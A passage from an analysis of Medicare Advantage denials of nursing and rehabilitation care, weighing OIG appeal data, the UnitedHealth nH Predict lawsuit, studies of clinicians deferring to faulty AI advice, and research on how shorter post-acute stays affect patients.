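HHS OIG's 2018 *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* found that from 2014 to 2016, insurers reversed 75 percent of the denials that patients and providers appealed, or about 216,000 a year. However, patients and providers appealed only 1 percent of denials. These counts combine refusals to approve care with refusals to pay for care already provided. A clinic may not bother to contest a small bill, so the 1 percent figure is a poor guide to how often patients appeal when a plan refuses to cover a nursing facility stay.

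The office also examined Medicare's 2015 audits of the plans. Auditors cited 56 percent of the contracts they checked for inappropriate denials and 45 percent for denial letters with missing or incorrect information. These are shares of contracts, so they don't show what share of denials were inappropriate. A faulty letter makes a denial harder to appeal, which may help explain why so few people appealed.

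HHS OIG (2022) reviewed a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. The sample contained 250 refused requests and 250 refused payments from 15 of the largest insurers, all from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. They concluded that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For a sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

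This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of wrongful denials. But it covers all kinds of care, and 250 cases are too few to give a reliable figure for nursing stays alone. The sample also predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare, which UnitedHealth says began that July.

The two studies of June 2026 covered only post-acute care. HHS OIG collected admission requests from June 2024 from 19 insurers that together had 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members. For skilled nursing facilities, it found that insurers denied 12 percent of requests, patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. There were about 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026).

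The companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. Insurers denied far more of these requests, 54 percent and 65 percent respectively, but reversed fewer than half of the denials that patients appealed.

### What an overturn rate can prove

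The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that an insurer or reviewer reverses. Out of 100 denials of nursing facility admission, patients appeal 18 and the insurer reverses 17. If each reversal corrected a mistake, the number of wrongful denials is between 17, if the insurer was right about all 82 people who did not appeal, and 99, if it was wrong about all of them. Across the 19 insurers, the number of wrongful denials in June 2024 could have been anywhere from 2,313 to about 13,400.

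The table applies the same calculation to other groups of denials. The figures for all requests in 2024 come from KFF and are cited in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026). KFF also gives the appeal rates for each type of facility.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
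|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests and bills, 2014–2016 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% | 99.75% |
| All requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Where the true share of wrongful denials lies depends on who appeals. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so unappealed denials would be less likely to be wrong. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or have no relative to do it for them. A hospital that needs the bed may also accept home care instead of contesting the denial.

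The 2022 study suggests that strong cases are more likely to reach an appeal. Insurers reversed 75 percent of appealed denials in 2014 to 2016, but reviewers found that only 13 percent of a random sample of denied requests from 2019 had been wrongly denied. The two figures cover different years and mixes of cases, but the gap between them is very large.

If 13 percent of the nursing denials that nobody appealed were wrong, then about 28 in 100 nursing denials were wrong overall, affecting about 3,700 people in June 2024. If the unappealed denials were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 56 in 100, or 7,600 people. Appeal data cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

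The overturn rate is also a misleading way to compare types of care. Of every 100 requests for a nursing facility, insurers denied 12 and later reversed 2 of those denials. Of every 100 requests for inpatient rehabilitation, they denied 54 and later reversed 7. A patient seeking rehabilitation was more than three times as likely to receive a denial that the insurer later reversed, even though the overturn rate for rehabilitation was less than half the rate for nursing facilities.

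### Why insurers reverse so many nursing denials

One explanation is missing documentation, part of the context that the trade group AHIP said the inspector general had disregarded, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Medicare's records make this plausible, since CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services* attributes 75.5 percent of improper payments for nursing facility stays in the 2024 reporting period to insufficient documentation.

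Suppose a patient qualifies for nursing care, but the hospital leaves out a therapist's notes and the insurer denies the request. The hospital then appeals and sends the notes. The denial was wrong in its result, though the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. The patient still has to wait for the appeal. Appeals over skilled nursing care took an average of six days from the request to the final decision, and 17 percent took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, had asked the inspector general to study these denials.

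Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, a difference that missing paperwork does not easily explain. Some insurers may have sicker members or deal with better-organized hospitals, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide range. For-profit insurers denied 13 percent of requests, compared with 8 percent for nonprofit insurers. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, the inspector general wrote that "financial incentives may be partially driving higher denial rates" at some insurers.

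The paperwork explanation also fits poorly with denials for people who already lived in a nursing home. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of these residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers thought that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others thought that some residents were too impaired to take a meaningful part in daily therapy. These are matters of policy or medical judgement, so an insurer could deny a request on either ground even with a complete file. Sending residents back without skilled care would also save the insurer money, since a skilled stay costs it more. A particular patient may be too impaired for daily therapy, but Medicare also covers skilled care that only slows a decline.

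Insurers may also reverse a denial to protect the plan's star rating, as Senate staff suggested. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede the ones it does receive. UnitedHealth's figures fit this idea. It received 42 percent of the nursing appeals, or about 1,030, and reversed 99.7 percent of them, upholding about three denials. An insurer that judged every appeal on its merits would probably find more than three correct denials among a thousand, unless its first reviews were extremely poor.

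But the star rating gives insurers the same reason to settle appeals over long-term care hospitals, and they reversed only 36 percent of the denials appealed there. Cost may explain the difference, since a stay in a long-term care hospital is much more expensive than one in a nursing facility. The long-term care hospital denials may also have been correct more often. If insurers do settle some nursing facility appeals without regard to the patient's condition, some of the denials they reversed were correct, and the true share of wrongful denials could be below 17 percent.

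Individual insurers' overturn rates are just as hard to interpret. CVS reversed more than 80 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials but 10 percent of those for long-term care hospitals. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials, while Humana reversed 14 percent. Humana's low rate could mean that its denials were sound or that it upheld wrongful ones on appeal, and a regulator who treated a low overturn rate as a sign of quality would reward an insurer in either case.

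Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the contents of the file at the first decision with its contents on appeal. The inspector general plans an in-depth review of sample case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

### Denials for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals

The three largest insurers denied these requests more often than most of their competitors. The table gives their rates for June 2024, from Becker's Payer Issues, along with naviHealth's rates for all the insurers it worked for.

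| | Long-term care hospital | Inpatient rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| CVS | 80% | 51% |
| The other 16 insurers | 42% | 41% |
| naviHealth, for all its clients | 73% | 68% |

In their July 2026 letter to Humana, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senators wrote that the company had denied 72 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 41 percent at the smaller insurers. This appears to be a mistake, because Becker's Payer Issues, TechTarget and Medicare Rights Center's *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care* all give 72 percent as Humana's rate for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent as its rate for rehabilitation. A similar mix-up would explain why the senators' letter to CVS gives two rates for rehabilitation, 80 percent and 50.7 percent.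 The first matches CVS's rate for long-term care hospitals, and the second matches its rate for rehabilitation.

The senators also wrote that the problem had "if anything, intensified" since the period covered by the Senate report. The corrected rates show this for some insurers but not all. Compared with the 2022 figures in the Senate report, Humana's denial rate rose from 6.3 to 13.5 percent for nursing facilities and by more than ten percentage points for long-term care hospitals. CVS's rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals also rose. UnitedHealth's rates fell from 71 to 66 percent for rehabilitation and from 84 to 71 percent for long-term care hospitals. A single month may not be typical of a whole year, so small changes are weak evidence of a trend.

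High denial rates are especially hard to judge for rehabilitation, because experts disagree about who qualifies. In an earlier audit of traditional Medicare, the inspector general (HHS OIG) concluded that 84 percent of the money it examined had paid for rehabilitation stays that were not reasonable and necessary. After rehabilitation facilities objected, the office reexamined the matter. Its *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) attributed the differing interpretations of the rules to unclear Medicare requirements. Even at a 66 percent denial rate, most denials could be correct under the audit's strict reading of the rules, but many of them would be wrong under a more generous one.

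Insurers still interpreted the same rules very differently. Healthfirst denied 4 percent of requests for rehabilitation, and UPMC Health System denied 8 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals. Patients with similar needs may therefore get different care depending on their insurer.

Insurers also say these figures are out of date, Fierce Healthcare reported, because the data come from 2024 and insurers have since cut their prior authorization requirements. Fewer requirements would spare some patients the process but would not show whether insurers have become more accurate in the cases they still review.

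### Where the "90 percent error rate" comes from

The best-known number in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the "90% error rate" of nH Predict. The original *Class Action Complaint* of November 2023 included this figure and the claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but neither number comes from a test of the tool.

The 90 percent figure comes from a sentence in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, where the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that over 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. Lawyers use this phrase for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove. The plaintiffs cite no source for the number and do not limit it to denials that involved nH Predict. They must mean 90 percent of *appealed* denials, because 90 percent of all denials could not be reversed if hardly anyone appealed.

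In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and writes that the number appears to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, not only its own. The plaintiffs also allege that over 80 percent of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, citing a 2023 statement by Senator Blumenthal. UnitedHealth denies that this is true of its own denials. However, its overturn rate for nursing facility admissions in June 2024 was 99.7 percent, higher than either number in the complaint. Its rate across all types of care could be lower.

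The complaint's 0.2 percent appeal rate comes from a KFF study of 2021 data on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves outside Medicare. The plaintiffs cite the study's title in a footnote, but Healthcare Dive repeated the number without mentioning the type of plan. Medicare Advantage patients and their providers appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests in 2024. In June 2024, they appealed 18 percent of nursing denials, 90 times the rate in the complaint.

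Even if both numbers were right, they would not establish an error rate. Of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal two and win about 90 percent of the time, but those appeals would not show how many of the other 998 denials were wrongful. The share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from about 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent, so a very low appeal rate makes the 90 percent figure weaker evidence about denials overall.

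Nor does an overturn rate measure a forecast's accuracy, since an insurer can wrongly deny care even when the forecast is accurate.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about what UnitedHealth knew. A company that reverses nearly every appealed nursing denial has good reason to suspect a problem with its first reviews, regardless of what share of unappealed denials are wrongful.

### Whether the figures implicate nH Predict

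naviHealth handled half of all the nursing facility requests in the 2026 study. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm for these results, on the grounds that the company uses it to decide prior authorizations.

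That conclusion conflicts with UnitedHealth's court filing, in which the company says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. The requests in the study date from 13 months later. If this is true, the tool played no direct part in any of these denials, and the 97 percent figure is not evidence about its accuracy.

For the other two types of facility, naviHealth's denial rates were about five times as high, at 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth Group maintains that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type, and a naviHealth executive has sworn to this.

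Other reviewers also deny rehabilitation and long-term care hospital requests much more often than nursing facility requests, so comparing naviHealth with them separately for each type of care is fairer. For nursing facilities, naviHealth's denial rate was about 1.4 times everyone else's (14 percent against about 10 percent). naviHealth processed more than a third of the rehabilitation and long-term care hospital requests combined. If it handled a third of each type, the other reviewers denied about 47 percent of rehabilitation requests, and naviHealth's rate was about 1.4 times theirs for rehabilitation and about 1.2 times theirs for long-term care hospitals.

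naviHealth was therefore stricter than other reviewers for every type of care, whether or not it had ever used the tool there. That suggests a common cause, such as its criteria, its training, its financial incentives or the wishes of the insurers that hire it. UnitedHealth's own denial rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals were close to naviHealth's, so the contractor may have been applying its owner's policy. The inspector general suggested that contractors and insurers may also interpret Medicare's rules differently, which would help explain why insurers reverse so many of their contractors' denials.

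The comparison is rough because naviHealth's clients may have had sicker or healthier patients than other insurers did. The comparison also depends partly on UnitedHealth's sworn account of how it used the tool. But if that account is right, an insurer's incentives can lead to high denial rates without a length-of-stay forecast. Humana's training sessions for reviewers are some evidence of this too.

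### Appeals against coverage cut-offs

The inspector general's 2026 studies cover only admissions, while coordinators use nH Predict mainly for patients already in a nursing facility. The studies do not count the further requests that facilities must send during a stay to keep coverage going, which average two to four per stay, according to LeadingAge.

The most useful figures on cut-offs come from Acentra Health, the contractor that decides fast appeals in 29 states. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 93 percent of its appeals from nursing facility patients came from Medicare Advantage members, who made up 51.6 percent of Medicare beneficiaries in those states, as Lipschutz reports. Per person, Medicare Advantage members were about 12 times as likely to appeal as people in traditional Medicare. (Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* puts the share at 88 percent, which would make them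 about seven times as likely.)

This gap is expected under the payment rules, but it does not by itself show that the plans were wrong. Some patients in traditional Medicare may stay longer than they need to, and nobody would appeal an overlong stay.

The results of the appeals are more informative, because an outside reviewer with no star rating to protect decides them. Acentra judged the plan wrong in 48 percent of the Medicare Advantage cut-offs that patients appealed, according to American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). That is about half the rate at which insurers reverse their own nursing admission denials. The two rates measure different kinds of decisions, but the gap adds to the suspicion that insurers grant some admission appeals for reasons other than the patient's condition.

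Acentra's focused review of Medicare Advantage cut-offs found a much higher figure, with 92 percent of patients still needing skilled nursing or therapy when they received a notice. It also found that 72 percent were at high risk of decline, injury or a return to hospital if they left. Lipschutz, of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, treats this as evidence that plans routinely end coverage too soon.

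The 92 percent and 48 percent figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. A patient can need skilled therapy but still not meet Medicare's test for a nursing facility, for example if home visits three times a week would be enough. The focused review may also have covered harder cases than the appeals as a whole. Either way, it covered only patients whose cases reached Acentra, so it does not show that 92 percent of all cut-offs were wrong.

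The strongest evidence of wrongful denials comes from repeated notices. Among Medicare Advantage patients, 27 percent of notices were repeats during the same nursing home stay, and one patient received 12 after winning earlier appeals. When patients appealed repeat notices, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan 77 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for cut-off appeals in general, even though a plan that has just lost an appeal should have a better reason before trying again. The former naviHealth coordinator described the same practice to STAT, saying that a new denial almost always followed a successful appeal. Acentra's figures do not show how often a successful appeal led to another notice.

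Acentra Health's chief medical officer said that these denials were often "just repeated on regular intervals, like weekly intervals". Acentra attributes some repeated appeals to problems at the nursing home, such as records that fail to show a daily need for skilled care or treatment goals that staff have not updated. Another reason it gives is that plans "rely on timelines rather than individualized clinical review". Former naviHealth employees described a similar practice, and Acentra is a contractor with access to the medical records. But its figures combine all insurers, so they cannot show whether naviHealth's patients fared worse than others or whether notices followed the nH Predict forecast.

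Appeal counts can also leave out what happens to the patient. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, whose doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in a nursing facility. Her plan sent the first denial notice after seven days. She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks, and left after the last denial. Her pressure wounds then worsened and she lost her leg. She had presumably won most of the appeals, since the notices kept coming, and each win would count in the statistics as a corrected mistake. Her case comes from an organisation that helps patients appeal, and it does not prove that leaving early caused the amputation.

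Nobody appears to have published how many cut-off notices the plans issue, or what share of them patients appeal. Without those numbers, no one can calculate even a minimum and maximum for the share of cut-offs that are wrongful, although the 2026 studies make this possible for admissions.

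## Studies of whether human reviewers correct an algorithm

Insurers say that a physician makes every medical denial. If so, a wrong forecast or recommendation should do no harm if the physician notices the mistake. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether insurers' own medical directors notice such mistakes. The closest evidence comes from studies in which clinicians judged cases after seeing right or wrong computer advice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for accepting such advice despite evidence against it.

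### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states for *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read the files of nine hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three files came without AI advice. For the other six, a model scored how likely each condition was, and in three of those files at least one score was likely to mislead.

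The main results cover the decisions on which the model was nearly always wrong. Clinicians got 62 percent of these right without advice and 50 percent right after seeing the model's scores, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no decision. A clinician who always followed the model would have been right only about 11 percent of the time, so the clinicians corrected many of its errors, but they still made more mistakes than they did without it.

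About half of the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, even though the researchers had told them that a deferral could mean anything.

The experiment did not involve coverage decisions, but it suggests that a tool that can only approve care may still influence how reviewers judge the requests it leaves to them. An insurer's reviewer has more reason than these clinicians did to infer something from the tool's lack of output, because the software really did not approve the request.

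Training does not seem to solve the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with errors, since the advice on the other three was sound.

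Experience helps reviewers catch an algorithm's errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI was right about the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

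### Time pressure and explanations

A numerical forecast, such as a predicted length of stay, can pull a person's estimate towards it even if the person does not adopt it outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested a similar task, in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which were about 7 percent of all the estimates. Time pressure did not change that share, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Cigna's batch denials took an average of 1.2 seconds each, far less time than participants had in any of these experiments.

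The evidence for explaining the advice, a common remedy, is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an earlier trial by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with its medical sources and could change their own. This raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

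In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already changed their minds. Still, the result is a reason for concern about tools that select evidence for a reviewer, as UnitedHealthcare's Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization did. A note that a patient walked 50 feet is real evidence of progress and can make a denial look well founded even if the patient still needs daily therapy.

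### Language models as coverage reviewers

A few studies have tested AI on coverage decisions themselves, but without a human reviewer to check the result. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to act as an insurer's medical reviewer. It had to choose between a costly transfer of tissue from the forearm and a simple skin graft to repair the tongue after cancer surgery. The researchers ran 19,900 simulations with the same cancer, changing only the patient's personal details.

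The model approved the costlier operation for 73 percent of 30-year-old Asian men and 30 percent of 30-year-old Black men. The pattern changed when the researchers also gave the patient's social status, with the model approving the operation for 57 percent of well-off Black patients and 24 percent of well-off white patients. Most of the differences disappeared once the prompt described the tumour's effects and stated that the forearm tissue would work better, which more or less gave the model the answer. Even then, it approved the operation for only 60 percent of patients who used illegal drugs.

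In the runs that compared age, sex and race, the model's written reasons never mentioned sex or race. A physician who checked one file at a time would therefore have seen a plausible medical explanation and no sign of a problem, even with more time per case. Only someone who compared many decisions could find the problem.

Language models also often fail to identify incomplete files. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on 222 cases under South Korea's coverage rules for cancer drugs. The models were right in 78 to 89 percent of cases overall, but they correctly identified cases with too little information to decide only 45 to 70 percent of the time. Reviewers most need a warning to ask for more records in these cases.

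In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out whole insurer reviews in a simulated office, including the nurse's and the physician's steps. The best agent passed 41 percent of these tasks in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. An agent could fail a task over paperwork alone, so its rate of wrong coverage decisions may be lower than 59 percent.

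Doctors' offices can also use AI to ask insurers for approval. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that three models wrote request letters with strong clinical content but weaker administrative details. The researchers deliberately left each insurer's denial criteria out of the prompt, which may explain part of the weakness.

### How many insurers use AI for these decisions

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, published a survey of AI use in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Sixteen states used their legal powers to require large health insurers to respond between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the 93 companies that responded, 84 percent used AI somewhere in their health insurance business.

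Humphreys (2025) reports in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that 52 of the 76 companies selling individual plans were using, planning to use, or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and nine said the same about denying them. Actual use was lower, with Mello and colleagues reporting from the same survey that 37 percent of insurers were using AI for prior authorization. Some of the nine companies may only have been exploring AI denials, but their answers do not fit the industry's usual assurance that AI only speeds up approvals.

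The survey covered individual, employer and student plans, not Medicare Advantage, so it does not measure the use of AI in decisions about older patients' nursing stays. It also relied on the companies' own descriptions of their practices. Its definition of AI includes simple statistical models but not fixed sets of rules, so Cigna's PxDx would probably not count.

Of the 84 insurers that answered the questions on testing, 25 did not audit their models and 20 did not document an analysis of errors. Humphreys does not report how often human reviewers rejected a model's recommendation, a figure that would have been more useful for judging the physician safeguard.

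Doctors who deal with insurers doubt that the safeguard works. In December 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,000 practising physicians. Only 24 percent said appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials made on medical grounds. Among those who had discussed a case with the insurer's representative in a peer-to-peer review, held by phone or in a meeting, 16 percent said the representative often or always had the right qualifications.

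The AMA, which ran the survey, campaigns against prior authorization, and the respondents are physicians whose requests insurers refuse. They can judge from a conversation whether a reviewer understood the medicine, but they cannot see how the reviewer used an algorithm. Six in ten were concerned that AI may increase denials further. An earlier AMA survey found almost the same share. Lubell (2025) reports that earlier result on the AMA's website under the headline *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*, although the physicians had reported a fear rather than something they had observed.

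### Can a physician's signature make a flawed tool look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green finds that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools seem legitimate, since an agency can adopt a tool without fixing it if everyone believes a person will catch the errors. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

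Green wrote about governments, but the argument fits insurers well, because they can say that physicians make the denials regardless of whether a tool is accurate or how managers use it. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warned against treating even a requirement for "meaningful" review as a cure.

The main counterargument is that reviewers often do improve the result. Chanda's physicians corrected nearly five mistakes for every right answer they gave up. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and in only 12 of those did the pathologists do harm by adopting its error. The experiments with the worst results used advice that was wrong unusually often, and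 several lacked things a doctor would normally have, such as a patient to examine. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received AI-generated assessments.

Removing the algorithm would not eliminate mistakes, because human reviewers and older software also make frequent errors, as Stanford Health Policy points out. Overriding a tool does not always improve the decision, either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images without help and then saw an AI's diagnosis, which differed from theirs in 499 cases. They rejected the AI's advice in 104 of those cases and were right in only 33 of the 104. If a tool is accurate, a low override rate may be a good sign.

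This reply is strong for diagnosis, but it depends on reviewers having time, good information and freedom to disagree. Green's argument is strongest where they lack these, and reviewers can meet a rule that requires only a signature whether they have them or not. The Becker's Payer Issues article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* reports that Mello's team wanted to know how long people spend on the files they deny, a figure insurers have not shared.

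### Differences between the experiments and an insurer's office

The clinicians in these studies could reject the advice without penalty. They had no target for agreeing with it and did not risk their jobs by disagreeing, unlike former naviHealth coordinators, who say their managers set targets and threatened their jobs. People who defer to a computer when they are free to ignore it will probably defer more when disagreement can count against them, so the experiments may understate deference at an insurer. The experiments also did not test whether pressure in the other direction, such as penalties for wrongful denials, might make reviewers more careful.

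Other differences between the experiments and insurers' reviews could mean that the experiments overstate reviewers' deference. Participants knew that a mistake in a written case would not harm a real patient. An insurer's medical director may also have judged thousands of similar requests, and experience reduced deference among the radiologists.

If UnitedHealth's medical directors never see the nH Predict forecast, these findings apply mainly to its coordinators. The directors may then defer to the coordinators' views, but these experiments did not examine that possibility.

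Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. Jabbour's results support this when the tool is wrong. But reviewers would also lose the tool's help when it is right, which was most of the time in Chanda's study.

An insurer could measure both effects by taking a random sample of closed cases, removing the original decisions, and giving the same files to two groups of medical directors, only one of which sees the algorithm's output. Independent physicians could then judge which patients had met Medicare's test. If the group that saw the output wrongly denied more of those patients, the physicians' signatures would not be an adequate safeguard. If both groups did equally well, insurers would have direct evidence for their defence.

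## Studies of what shorter stays do to patients

If reviewers miss a tool's mistakes, some patients will lose coverage that Medicare's rules entitle them to, but this may not harm them. A patient who still qualifies for a nursing facility may recover just as well at home with a capable spouse and regular therapy visits. Patients can also come to harm after a plan properly stops paying. Someone who no longer needs skilled care may still fall at home because nobody is there to help. Large studies mostly find that shorter stays do little harm on average, but they provide much less evidence about patients who need unusually long stays.

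### The case that many stays are too long

The insurers' best argument starts with traditional Medicare, where post-acute care accounts for nearly three-quarters of the regional variation in spending, according to *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018). If patients in one region get far more of this care than similar patients elsewhere, some of it is probably unnecessary, although patients in low-spending regions may also be getting too little.

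Payment rules help explain long stays. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, and patients pay nothing for the first 20 days. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) examined 5.6 million stays in traditional Medicare and found that patients left on day 20 more often than on any other day. Recovery does not depend on when co-payments start, so money must have influenced when some of them left.

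Kumar's team studied 286,850 people who entered a nursing facility after breaking a hip between 2011 and mid-2015. The researchers compared Medicare Advantage members with traditional Medicare patients in the same facility, and weighted the two groups to match on age, other illnesses, mental state and other recorded traits. They expected the Medicare Advantage members to do worse. Members stayed 5.1 fewer days and had 12 fewer minutes of therapy a day, but the share who returned to hospital within 30 days was 1.2 percentage points lower. The share who went home and stayed out of institutions for at least 30 days was 3.2 percentage points higher. Members regained slightly less function, by 0.4 points on a 28-point scale, but the smallest change that matters to a patient is usually two points.

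A larger and more recent study, *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It analysed 3.46 million hospital stays from 2015 and 2021. Medicare Advantage grew from 32 to 46 percent of Medicare between those years. The researchers identified people in Medicare Advantage in 2021 whose records suggested they would probably have been in traditional Medicare in 2015. They compared changes in this group's care and outcomes with changes for similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

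Nursing facility stays shortened by 6.3 days more in the Medicare Advantage group than in traditional Medicare, and the share of nursing facility patients whose daily functioning improved rose by 2.7 percentage points more. Over the 100 days after hospital discharge, the readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower relative to traditional Medicare, and the death rate was 0.3 points lower.

These results support the claim that members did no worse more firmly than the claim that they did better. The matching left large differences between the years. In the Medicare Advantage group, 44 percent of the 2015 patients also had Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 patients. The researchers adjusted for this, but the estimated benefit depends on how well the adjustment worked. In 2021, before adjustment, 22.8 percent of Medicare Advantage patients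 and 23.1 percent of the others returned to hospital, and 11.3 percent of each group died.

The results also do not show that ending coverage makes shorter stays safe. Kumar's team suggests that plans may do well because they use efficient facilities and have case managers who follow each patient's progress. The choice of facility cannot explain much of the team's own result, since they compared patients within the same facility. A plan could keep its case managers and still pay for every patient who needed a longer stay.

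### A randomized trial of reduced facility care

In 2016, Medicare began Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement, a bundled payment programme that made hospitals responsible for the cost of a hip or knee replacement and nearly all care in the following 90 days. Hospitals that spent less than a target could share the savings, and from 2017 those that spent more could owe a penalty. Medicare randomly assigned 75 metropolitan areas to the programme and left 121 as controls, so patients' choice of insurance cannot explain the results.

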